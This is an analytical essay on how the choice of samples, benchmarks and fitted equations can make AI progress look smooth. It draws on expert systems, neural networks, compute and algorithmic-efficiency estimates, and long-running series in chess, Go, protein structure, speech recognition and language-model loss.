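Today's charts of AI capability leave out expert systems for an innocent reason. Placing systems on a common scale requires shared tests, and expert systems never had a shared benchmark. XCON configured computers and a medical program diagnosed infections, so neither could attempt the other's task, let alone a modern language test. Rule counts can't replace a benchmark, since thousands of extra rules might cover rare cases without making a program much more capable. Most current charts also start with language models, decades too late to include expert systems.

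The usual list of drivers includes expert systems under its first entry, hand-coded rules. Statistical learning comes next, but the list omits that people in 1990 expected hand-coded rules to do well for another decade.

Expert systems stalled as a route to more capable AI, but rule-based processing remained useful. It became a feature of Oracle and other database systems, as Senator notes, and companies renamed much of the same idea "business logic" during the 1990s. In *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), people in the industry said they stopped calling a program artificial intelligence once it was successful. A history that includes only things still called AI will therefore miss some useful technology as well as some dead ends.

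### Neural networks, read at different dates

Neural networks are harder to classify as a success or a failure because the answer depends on when the judgment is made. They underlie modern AI, but for most of their history a reasonable observer could have called them a failure.

| Date of reading | What the reader would have found | Likely label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expects no spectacular results for a decade or two | Unproven | Muehlhauser |
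| 1983 | A major AI textbook dismisses them in two sentences | Failed | Communications of the ACM |
| 1990 | Researchers are interested, but there are few commercial uses | Unproven | Cutter Information Corp. |
| 1996 | Commercial machines use them to read cheques | Useful for narrow tasks | Communications of the ACM |
| 2000 | They remain marginal after a burst of interest in the mid-1990s | Stalled | Communications of the ACM |
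| 2015 | They have beaten specialized programs at recognizing images, and investment is pouring in | Winner | Communications of the ACM |

In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich wrote of attempts to build learning programs from random networks that "none of them have met with any degree of success". Most computer scientists believed the same. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 that networks with one layer of adjustable weights could recognize only a limited range of patterns, and funding had dwindled to almost nothing.

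A reader in 1990 could see both approaches judged together in the newsletter that declared the AI winter over. It had predicted that neural networks would interest researchers in 1989 but produce few commercial applications, and it marked this prediction as correct. The prediction was right for that year, but anyone who used the same evidence to pick the main driver of the following decades would have chosen the wrong approach.

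Research on neural networks continued while they were out of favour, often outside computer science departments and under names such as pattern recognition. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published back-propagation, a method for training networks with several layers. Bell Labs used neural networks to read handwritten digits, and its technology went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996.

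*Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) recommended convolutional networks, which look for the same features all over an image, for reading documents. Simard and colleagues wrote that the most important step was to get as large a training set as possible, and they enlarged theirs with distorted copies of existing examples. AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, was also a convolutional network.

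In 2000, neural networks were stalled in the sense that they were not driving the field and nobody could say when they would, but they had not reached their limit. Back-propagation came 26 years before AlexNet, and much of that wait was for data and computing power. The cheap general-purpose computers that had supplanted expert systems later made large neural networks affordable, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* points out, but a list of AI methods and their test scores would not have shown this connection.

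Histories written after 2012 can make the earlier years look like steady progress, because the writer knows which papers to connect. At the time, even specialists could lose track of earlier work. In 1994 Haigh, then a student, interviewed the head of an AI research group at the University of Manchester, who counted neural networks as AI's most recent success. Haigh was startled when he reread the interview decades later, because he now knew that neural networks dated back to the field's earliest days.

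In 1963, Shannon compared AI research to drilling for oil, with "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling". Anyone calculating how often promising approaches succeed must decide how to count the unfinished ones, and the simplest way is to set a deadline. Counting from 1986, neural networks fail if an approach must become the field's main driver within 20 years of a promising result, but succeed if the deadline is 30 years. A forecaster looking ten years ahead should use a deadline of about ten years, even though this will count some eventual successes as failures.

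### What the denominator does to the odds

Laplace's rule gives a rough idea of how much the missing attempts matter. Suppose that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that before seeing any results we consider all values of that chance equally likely. After s successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With four successes in four attempts, this is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. If there were also four failures that nobody listed, it is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. The last column of the table gives the probability that the next two attempts both succeed, with the counts updated after the first.

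| Successes | Attempts | Next attempt succeeds | Next two both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 83% | 71% |
| 4 | 8 | 50% | 27% |
| 3 | 8 | 40% | 18% |
| 4 | 12 | 36% | 14% |

These counts are only illustrative, because there is no agreed list of the approaches that people expected to take over AI, and the true number of attempts could be more or less than eight. The third row shows the result of counting one borderline case as a failure instead of a success, as would happen to neural networks under a short deadline. The rule also treats the attempts as equally promising and independent, which they surely weren't.

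A better estimate would start from lists that people made before they knew the outcome. In a 1996 textbook chapter, the philosopher Andy Clark named three main approaches to AI: symbolic AI (which includes expert systems), neural networks, and artificial life, which drew on simulated evolution and simple robots. Neural networks went on to drive the field, artificial life faded as a discipline, and symbolic AI never regained its position. Case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a problem by adapting an earlier solution, was another candidate. Senator recalls that it dominated the main American AI conference in 1990, but it didn't take over the field either.

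An old list of approaches can record some that were later forgotten and still omit others that went on to succeed. Clark's list of three, for example, leaves out the statistical methods that had already entered the mainstream of language processing by about 1992.

Anyone estimating a success rate also has to decide what counts as one attempt. Cyc, a project begun in 1983 to write down everyday knowledge for computers, could count as a separate attempt or as one more expert system. Counting it separately adds a failure and lowers the estimated success rate. Published forecasts are a selected sample too, so they don't solve the problem. Muehlhauser warns that one collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI may be heavily biased, because many came from people the compilers could easily find through their own social networks.

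### When another approach fills the gap

Stalled approaches do not halt the frontier series if others carry the field forward. Expert systems disappointed their supporters, but AI as a whole did not stop. Forecasting that a particular method will keep improving is therefore different from forecasting that the best available result will, though the two are easy to confuse.

The chance of the second can be much higher. Suppose three approaches are competing to become the next driver, each with a 50% chance of success. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

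1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Even if half of all approaches failed, another would usually advance the frontier. Counting forgotten failures should therefore lower a forecaster's confidence in any one method more than their confidence in overall progress.

Speech recognition progressed while work elsewhere stalled. In 1984, IBM had a statistical system that could transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, though a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could produce usable transcripts of continuous speech. Expert systems boomed and collapsed during the same years. IBM did not regard its speech recognition work as AI, so a reader who followed only what people called AI would have missed it.

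But competing approaches are rarely independent. When expert systems fell out of fashion, grants for all kinds of AI research became harder to get, which affected students and postdocs who might have developed something else. Several approaches may also need the same advance, such as faster computers. If all three candidates in the example always succeeded or failed together, the chance of a successor would be back to 50%. In the 1990s, the loss of faith in expert systems partly compensated for this by making room for new ideas, and Haigh thinks the field became more varied as a result.

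A successor in one area may also do nothing for another. Better speech recognition did not give computers the everyday knowledge that Cyc was supposed to provide. Cyc received more than $500 million, by Haigh's account, but its original vision did not materialize. Large language models eventually picked up a great deal of this knowledge from text, but that better approach came decades after Cyc began.

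To judge whether reinforcement learning for reasoning will keep delivering gains for ten years, a forecaster needs to know how often methods at a similar stage kept delivering them. Judging whether AI will keep improving by whatever means requires different evidence: how many serious alternatives exist, whether the same obstacle could stop them all, and how long past gaps in progress lasted.

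## Smoothness built into samples and statistical models

Counting stalled methods requires a list of what people tried, and the most complete lists in machine learning are databases of trained models. Epoch AI's *AI Models* covers more than 3,500 models since 1950. Researchers use such data to estimate two trends behind many AI forecasts. One is the growth of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The other is algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Both are often drawn as steady exponentials, but a trend can look steady because of which models are in the data or because the equation fitted to them can only describe a steady trend.

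### Which models enter the database

To enter the database, a model needs reliable documentation, it has to learn from data, and somebody must actually have trained it. According to Epoch AI's documentation, its staff then mark a model as notable if it has at least one of the following:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is more
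- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a task of real interest, usually on a recognised benchmark
- equivalent historical significance
- equal notability in the staff's judgement

The learning requirement excludes expert systems such as XCON, so these data can't show the switch from hand-coded rules to learning. A small model that set no record and attracted few citations is also excluded, because it doesn't count as notable.

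Only 215 models date from before 2010, and they come mostly from textbooks and reviews written with hindsight. The rules admit early neural networks that did worse than rival methods at the time, but only because those networks influenced later work, so equally weak methods that had no later influence can't qualify the same way.

Expensive failures are more likely to be included, because a model can qualify on cost even if it disappointed everyone. But cost closely follows compute, so a chart of training compute now includes some models because they used a lot of it. The 1% rule also ties the threshold to the most expensive model. If that model cost $500 million, another would need to cost $5 million to qualify this way. In a separate forecast of model numbers, Epoch AI says that the number of published models well below the frontier could easily be four times its projections from notable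 models.

### How the inclusion rule changes the trend

The database grew out of *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. An earlier analysis of 15 systems had found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Another had found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

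Sevilla and colleagues thought the earlier analyses disagreed because those analyses covered few models and mixed ordinary models with a newer group of very large ones. But they first picked out the unusual models by eye and then chose statistical thresholds to match. They also removed five of their 123 models for using unusually little compute, often in new areas such as poker. They warned that their dataset was "biased in a number of important ways". However, the doubling time since 2010 was 5.6 months with or without the very large models.

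Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. The table shows how the result depends on which models are included.

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | Change in trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1-fold | None clear |
| Ten largest at each date, without two AlphaGo models | 2010–2024 | 5.3-fold | Slowed to 4.2-fold around 2018 |
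| Ten largest at each date, with them | 2010–2024 | 5.3-fold | Slowed to 3.3-fold around 2018 |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5-fold | None clear |
| Ten largest language models at each date | 2017–2024 | 10-fold | Slowed to 5-fold around 2020 |

Among the ten largest models, a trend with a break outperformed a single exponential in all 1,000 random resamples. A reader who saw only the first row would instead conclude that compute had followed one exponential for fourteen years. Noise probably explains much of the difference between the two samples. Notable models vary widely in size, and their mean squared error around a single exponential was 3.3, against 0.5 for the ten largest models without the AlphaGo pair. That much scatter could easily hide a change of slope that is obvious in the narrower sample.

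Some choices matter less. In a later analysis, Epoch AI got similar growth rates from the top 5, 10 and 15 models. Extrapolating from earlier data also worked reasonably well. Up to mid-2020, compute had grown 3.2-fold a year among notable models and 6.9-fold among the largest. Extending those rates from GPT-3 to December 2023 gives about 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, the largest model by then, was 5 × 10²⁵, which is between the two. But the forecasts differed fifteen-fold, and nobody in 2020 could have known which sample would give the closer forecast.

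### An equation that allows only steady progress

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than compute because nobody can observe it directly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, inferred it from 231 models that researchers had tested on the same few collections of text. (Anson Ho also led the later work on linking benchmarks.) They started from this equation:

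loss = E + A ÷ N_eff^α + B ÷ D_eff^β

E is the part of the loss, or prediction error, that no model can remove. The second term is the error from having a model of limited size, and the third is the error from having limited training data. A, B, α and β are constants. Algorithmic progress enters through the "effective" size and data:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

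N is the number of adjustable connections in the model, D is the amount of training data, Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. In words, each connection and each piece of data becomes more useful by a fixed percentage every year. Because compute is roughly proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D.

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate implies a 2.7-fold gain each year and, when extended over 2014 to 2023, a gain of roughly 22,000-fold, though they never observed a gain that large in their data.

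The two growth rates are the same in every year, so the equation gives 2017 the same progress as 2015, whatever researchers discovered. Suppose efficiency stayed flat for four years, jumped 100-fold, and then stayed flat for four more. An analyst who fits an exponential to those eight yearly values will report a 2.4-fold improvement every year. The fit looks respectable because it explains 76% of the variation in the logarithm of efficiency. The estimated trend would not show the jump, though someone who checked the errors year by year would see it.

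Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their model was not suited to finding short speed-ups or slowdowns. They tested for a single change of rate at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, while the other dates made little difference. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, appeared in June 2017. But they had little data from before 2017 and considered the test too weak to rule out smaller changes.

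They also added a term that let transformers differ from earlier designs, and estimated the transformer's advantage at 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of algorithmic progress in one step. The 95% interval, from 3.3-fold to 45.7-fold, corresponds to between one and four years. The equation could therefore show a jump once it included a term for one. Versions of the equation in which the exponents α and β changed over time predicted held-out models almost as well as the preferred one, so the data could barely distinguish steady progress from several alternatives.

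### When developers choose scale to suit their algorithms

The equation also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe, and that developers decide how much to scale after seeing how good their algorithms are. To keep the mathematics simple, he considers only training data:

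ln(loss) = ln B − β ln D − β g_D (Y − Y₀) − β ε

Here ε is how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of or behind that year's trend. The analyst can't observe ε and so attributes its effect to whatever variables correlate with it.

Suppose developers with better algorithms also use more data. Their low losses come from both, but the analyst attributes them entirely to data and overestimates β. Because datasets have grown over the years, this overestimate leaves less improvement to attribute to the passage of time, so the estimate of g_D, the yearly rate of progress, is too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data, the estimate is too high.

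Either pattern is plausible. A firm with skilled engineers may have both the best algorithms and the largest datasets. Or a firm with better algorithms may realize that it can release the leading model without paying for as much data as its rivals.

Whitfill simulated the effect using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The usual method estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed algorithm quality varies.

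Whitfill also compared estimates of β. It was about 0.37 in experiments that hold algorithms fixed, but Ho and colleagues estimated it at 0.04. If selection caused the whole difference, Ho and colleagues would have overstated progress about nine-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues suggested that the range of model sizes in their data caused the discrepancy.

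A constant correlation would distort the apparent rate of progress without creating a break, but a changing correlation could create one. With the simulation's numbers, if developers moved from the first pattern to the second, steady progress of 45% a year would appear to jump from 16.5% to 93% a year. A similar shift could also hide a real slowdown.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides some evidence about which pattern holds. The study covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates a separate level of efficiency for each of three periods and for each major developer, instead of assuming one exponential. Shared progress between the first and last periods was 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. That is close to the 2024 estimate, which did assume a constant annual rate.

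By this estimate, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Developers of larger models seemed to be less efficient, which would mean that the usual method overstates progress, but the result was not statistically significant. Separating developers doesn't fully solve Whitfill's problem, because two models from the same firm can differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, and the firm may still choose to scale up the designs that look best in its early tests.

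### Taking the innovations apart

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the innovations each saved less than half the compute, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the main type of language model before the transformer, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

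The benefit of the transformer depended on scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to the compute that notable models used in 2023 gives the following breakdown. Because the gains multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share |
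|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second row is the move from the "Kaplan" to the "Chinchilla" rules for dividing compute between model size and data. Its benefit also grows with compute at large scales. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total. Everything else produced a 2.6-fold gain, which is small for eleven years of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts that gain to a rate of 0.09 a year on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.99 for Ho and colleagues' estimate.

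The steady trend may instead come from a single invention. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so measured efficiency can keep rising exponentially for years after the transformer's introduction. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the mistake of treating the growing benefit of one old change as a stream of new ones.

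Gundlach and colleagues consider a hypothetical series of models that all use the same improved transformer, each with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over a standard transformer stays at twofold. Both calculations are correct, and nobody invents anything during the series. A forecaster who saw only the comparison with LSTMs would expect a steady supply of new ideas.

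Users of the best models did benefit from this growing advantage, so the smoothness is partly real. The switch to transformers changed the slope of efficiency against compute, and developers gained from this gradually as they used more compute. But this smoothness depends on compute continuing to grow. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has been "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

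Their total is very uncertain. Changing the gap between the two curves' exponents by 25% in either direction, with the measured loss at one small scale held fixed, gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an earlier figure of 6,930-fold, about twice the current one. Researchers have also spent much less effort on learning how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But in each variation Gundlach and colleagues tried, the two largest changes still accounted for most of the progress.

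In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared the effects of better training data and better model designs. They took one published model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two. At their largest scale, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs improved it 3.7-fold. Moving from the 2019 design and dataset to those from 2025 improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of about threefold.

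Progress was uneven across the designs and datasets chosen for each year. At the largest scale, the later NeoX design did worse than GPT-2, and the Pile dataset did much worse than the 2019 one. Noise may explain the first result, and the Pile's variety of sources may suit larger models or other tests. Still, a curve showing only the best result so far would have left out both setbacks. Patel and Han point out that their models were small and that choosing a different design or dataset for each year could change the results. They add that many innovations were meant to make very large training runs possible.

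### Ho's revised estimate

Anson Ho replied to several of these criticisms in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post that gives his own views. He accepted that his 2024 equation had wrongly treated all developers as equally good, and called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Error bars across the studies he reviewed ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Updated data had widened the interval for his own 2024 paper to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

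He nonetheless raised his estimate. His best guess is that software now improves efficiency about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The new estimate includes training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, which the 2024 estimate left out, so the two figures alone don't show that progress sped up.

Ho still expects fast progress partly because several methods gave high rates, but that agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates, which imply that compute requirements halve every 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two of the estimates are for training models and the third is for running them, and the post argues that the three similar rates have different explanations.

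Ho thinks Gundlach and colleagues are probably right that a few changes account for much of the measured gain, but he doubts an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude of compute. He also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than the delayed benefits of transformers. To settle how much each contributed, he wants experiments at larger scales that also vary the data and the later stages of training.

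## What series measured the same way throughout show

A forecaster can avoid many of these problems by using a series measured the same way before and after a change in what drove progress. This doesn't require joining old tests to new ones or fitting an equation that allows only steady progress. Forecasters can also use such series to test the selection objection. If the choice of benchmarks and metrics creates most of the smoothness in long charts, series that never changed their measure should show more stalls and jumps than those charts do.

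To qualify, a series should use the same task and scoring method for several years before and after a switch from one method to another. It should include scores for both the old and new methods, and those scores should have room to improve. Few series meet all these conditions. Chess, Go, protein structure prediction and speech recognition come close, as does a language model's loss on a fixed body of text.

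Long-lived series are also subject to survivorship bias. Researchers abandon tests on which nobody improves and retire those that systems master quickly, so progress on a test that lasts twenty years has probably been moderate and fairly regular. Fame creates the opposite bias, since Go and protein structure are well known partly because AI advanced suddenly there. The two biases may not cancel out, so these series are better evidence of what can happen when the driver of progress changes than of how often it happens.

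### Chess

Chess programs have played each other under the same rules for decades. On the Elo rating scale, a program rated d points above its opponent should on average score

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives 64%. This is the same S-curve that Ho and colleagues used to link benchmarks, and a rating list also connects old programs to new ones through chains of shared opponents. But the task never changes, and anyone can still run an old program against a new one.

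AI Impacts took its chess data from the Swedish Computer Chess Association's list, which starts in 1984. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of progress. The leading programs before and after it all judged positions with rules that people had written and tuned, so the jump didn't coincide with a switch in what drove progress.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, a later engine that used a neural network, learned to judge positions by playing against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) reports a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo points. It ran on specialized chips and never appeared on a public rating list.

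Stockfish offers a cleaner comparison because its developers added a small neural network to the existing engine in August 2020. In 60,000 fast games against the version without the network, the new version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo points. The developers had rated Stockfish 11 about 50 points above Stockfish 10, which was 14 months older, so the engine had been gaining around 44 points a year. The network therefore added about two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

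The rate of improvement hardly changed afterwards. According to its developers, Stockfish gained up to 96 points between April 2022 and September 2024, or about 40 a year. These rates are approximate, since the developers changed the opening positions they used in tests, and games between versions of one engine tend to exaggerate the difference between them. Still, chess supports the smooth-progress claim fairly well.

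### Go

The main source of progress in computer Go changed twice in ten years. Early programs relied on hand-coded knowledge of the game. In 2006 Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many partly random games from it. DeepMind's AlphaGo added deep neural networks in 2015.

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the size of this handicap gives a rough common measure of programs' strength. The program MoGo needed nine stones to beat a professional in August 2008. Zen needed four in March 2012, as did Crazy Stone in March 2013. That is a gain of five stones in 4.6 years, or about 1.1 a year, with none in the last year. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 with no handicap.

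Ratings give a better idea of the size of the jump. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver and colleagues rated Crazy Stone at 1,929 points and AlphaGo, running on a single machine, at 2,890. They equated 230 points with roughly one amateur rank, or about one handicap stone. AlphaGo was therefore about four ranks ahead of Crazy Stone, the best existing program, a gain that would have taken nearly four years at the earlier rate. A version running on many machines was another rank ahead, but some of that gain came from the extra hardware.

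Progress also sped up. DeepMind later rated the version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 at 3,739 and its January 2017 successor at 4,858, a gain of nearly five ranks in ten months. These ratings depend heavily on games among DeepMind's own programs, which may inflate them. The series is also short because DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in May 2017.

The switch to Monte Carlo search is harder to measure because handicaps normally stop at nine stones, and earlier programs were too weak for that range. In 1998 the amateur player Martin Müller gave the program Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and still won.

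AlphaGo would count as smooth progress by AI Impacts' ten-year standard, although many people remember it as one of the most abrupt advances in AI. A forecaster who extended the handicap trend in early 2015 would have expected programs to play professionals on equal terms in a few years. That forecast would have been right that programs would keep improving, but they closed most of the remaining gap sooner than it predicted.

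### Protein structure

Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has asked researchers to predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Because nobody can look up the answers, entrants can't tune their methods to them. The main score is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

where P₁ is the percentage of the protein's building blocks that the prediction places within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. CASP's organizers treat a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

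The hardest targets are proteins unlike any whose structure is already known. On these, the winners' median score rose little overall between 2006 and 2016. The average score of the best models then rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaFold first took part. In 2020, a redesigned AlphaFold had a median score of 87.0 on the hardest targets and 92.4 across all targets. The 2020 figures are only roughly comparable with those for 2016 and 2018, because they are medians for one group rather than averages of the best entries, but the increase is far too large for this difference in method to matter much.

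This jump is almost impossible to express in years, because the formula divides by the earlier rate of progress, which is close to zero when a series has stalled. If scores had been rising by half a point a year before 2016, the gain over the next two years would be a jump of about 24 years. At a quarter of a point a year, it would be 49 years.

There was some warning, though, in CASP's separate scores for predicting which parts of a protein touch each other. The best precision rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018, as researchers learned to infer contacts from the sequences of related proteins and then applied deep learning. Someone who followed only the main score would have missed the early part of that rise.

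CASP's targets change with every contest and vary in difficulty, so small changes in scores mean little. After 2020, predictions for single proteins also had little room left to improve, and CASP gave more attention to harder problems such as groups of proteins bound together.

### Speech recognition

Speech researchers measure word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Many used Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, in evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. In 2016 IBM reported that its own systems had error rates of 43% in 1995, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015. IBM reached 5.5% in 2017.

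| Period | Error rate | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 43% to 15.2% | 11% |
| 2004–2015 | 15.2% to 8.0% | 6% |
| 2015–2017 | 8.0% to 5.5% | 17% |

The rate of progress roughly halved after 2004 and later became faster than ever. Progress was probably even slower for part of the slow period, because deep neural networks reached Switchboard only in 2011. Robert Fortner's blog post *Rest in Peas* (2010) declared speech recognition dead and dated the plateau to 2001. The slowdown he noticed was real, though IBM's figures suggest it began a few years later than he thought, and he was wrong about what came next.

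The switch to deep neural networks barely shows as a jump in speech recognition error rates. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu cut the error rate from 27.4% to 18.5% by replacing the older statistical model of speech sounds with a deep network trained on the same 309 hours of speech. But an older-style system trained on 2,000 hours had already reached 18.6%. The new method was much better for a given amount of data, but at first it only matched older systems trained on more.

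IBM's 2004 figure comes from a different set of calls than its later ones, so the series isn't fully uniform. On the later test, 36 of the 40 speakers also appear in the usual training data, so every system scores better than it would on unfamiliar speakers. Microsoft measured human transcribers' error rate at 5.9% and IBM measured it at 5.1%, so whether a system at 5.5% has passed human performance depends on which measurement is used.

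### Loss on fixed text

Pretraining loss allows the same kind of comparison for language models. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, researchers give a model some text, such as "I really like", and look up the probability it assigned to the word that really came next. They repeat this for every token, meaning a word or part of a word, and average the negative logarithms:

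loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

OpenAI measured 13 models on the same held-out code from its own software. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a 37% chance, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

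The fall was far from steady. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The slow rate that Cotra and Denain fitted to the years before 2026 is therefore an average of an early drop and a long, nearly flat stretch. Their later rate is about seven times as fast, so nine months bring as much improvement as more than five years did before. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend make the later fall four to ten times as fast.

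The table combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A fixed measure shows both a stall and an acceleration, but this supports the selection objection less strongly than it appears to. The stall happened while reinforcement learning, whose gains loss doesn't capture, was becoming the main driver of progress.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
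|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was by far the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 both scored higher on capability. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost equal losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much a loss series leaves out. He predicted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on Epoch AI's index from the base model's loss and the release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The frontier for open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) did not show up in the loss. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which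 may differ.

The opposite puzzle arose in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly but Epoch AI's index and a similar one from METR showed no matching change in trend. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves. If OpenAI's models gained mostly from longer answers before 2026 and mostly from better prediction afterwards, a capability index could rise steadily throughout. Techkoll describes this as a hypothesis. It would mean that the index's smoothness was real even though its causes were uneven.

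Part of the curve's shape could also come from the measurement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split text into tokens differently from GPT-4o. If the newer method produces 5% fewer tokens from the same text, a model that predicts the text equally well will have about 5% higher loss per token, because each token carries more information. OpenAI may not have corrected for this, in which case the curve would understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. This can't explain the sharp fall in 2026 unless the tokens changed again.

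The held-out sample is also small, as OpenAI admits. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. He is concerned, among other things, that recent models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov found that using web text instead of code made little difference among open models, which eases that concern somewhat.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. The break coincides with a model known as Spud, finished around March 2026, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming together. If gw is right, the recent rate includes a good deal of catching up, and the rate over the whole record may be a better guide. Over that period, loss fell by nearly 0.06 a year, well above the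 earlier fitted rate and well below the later one.

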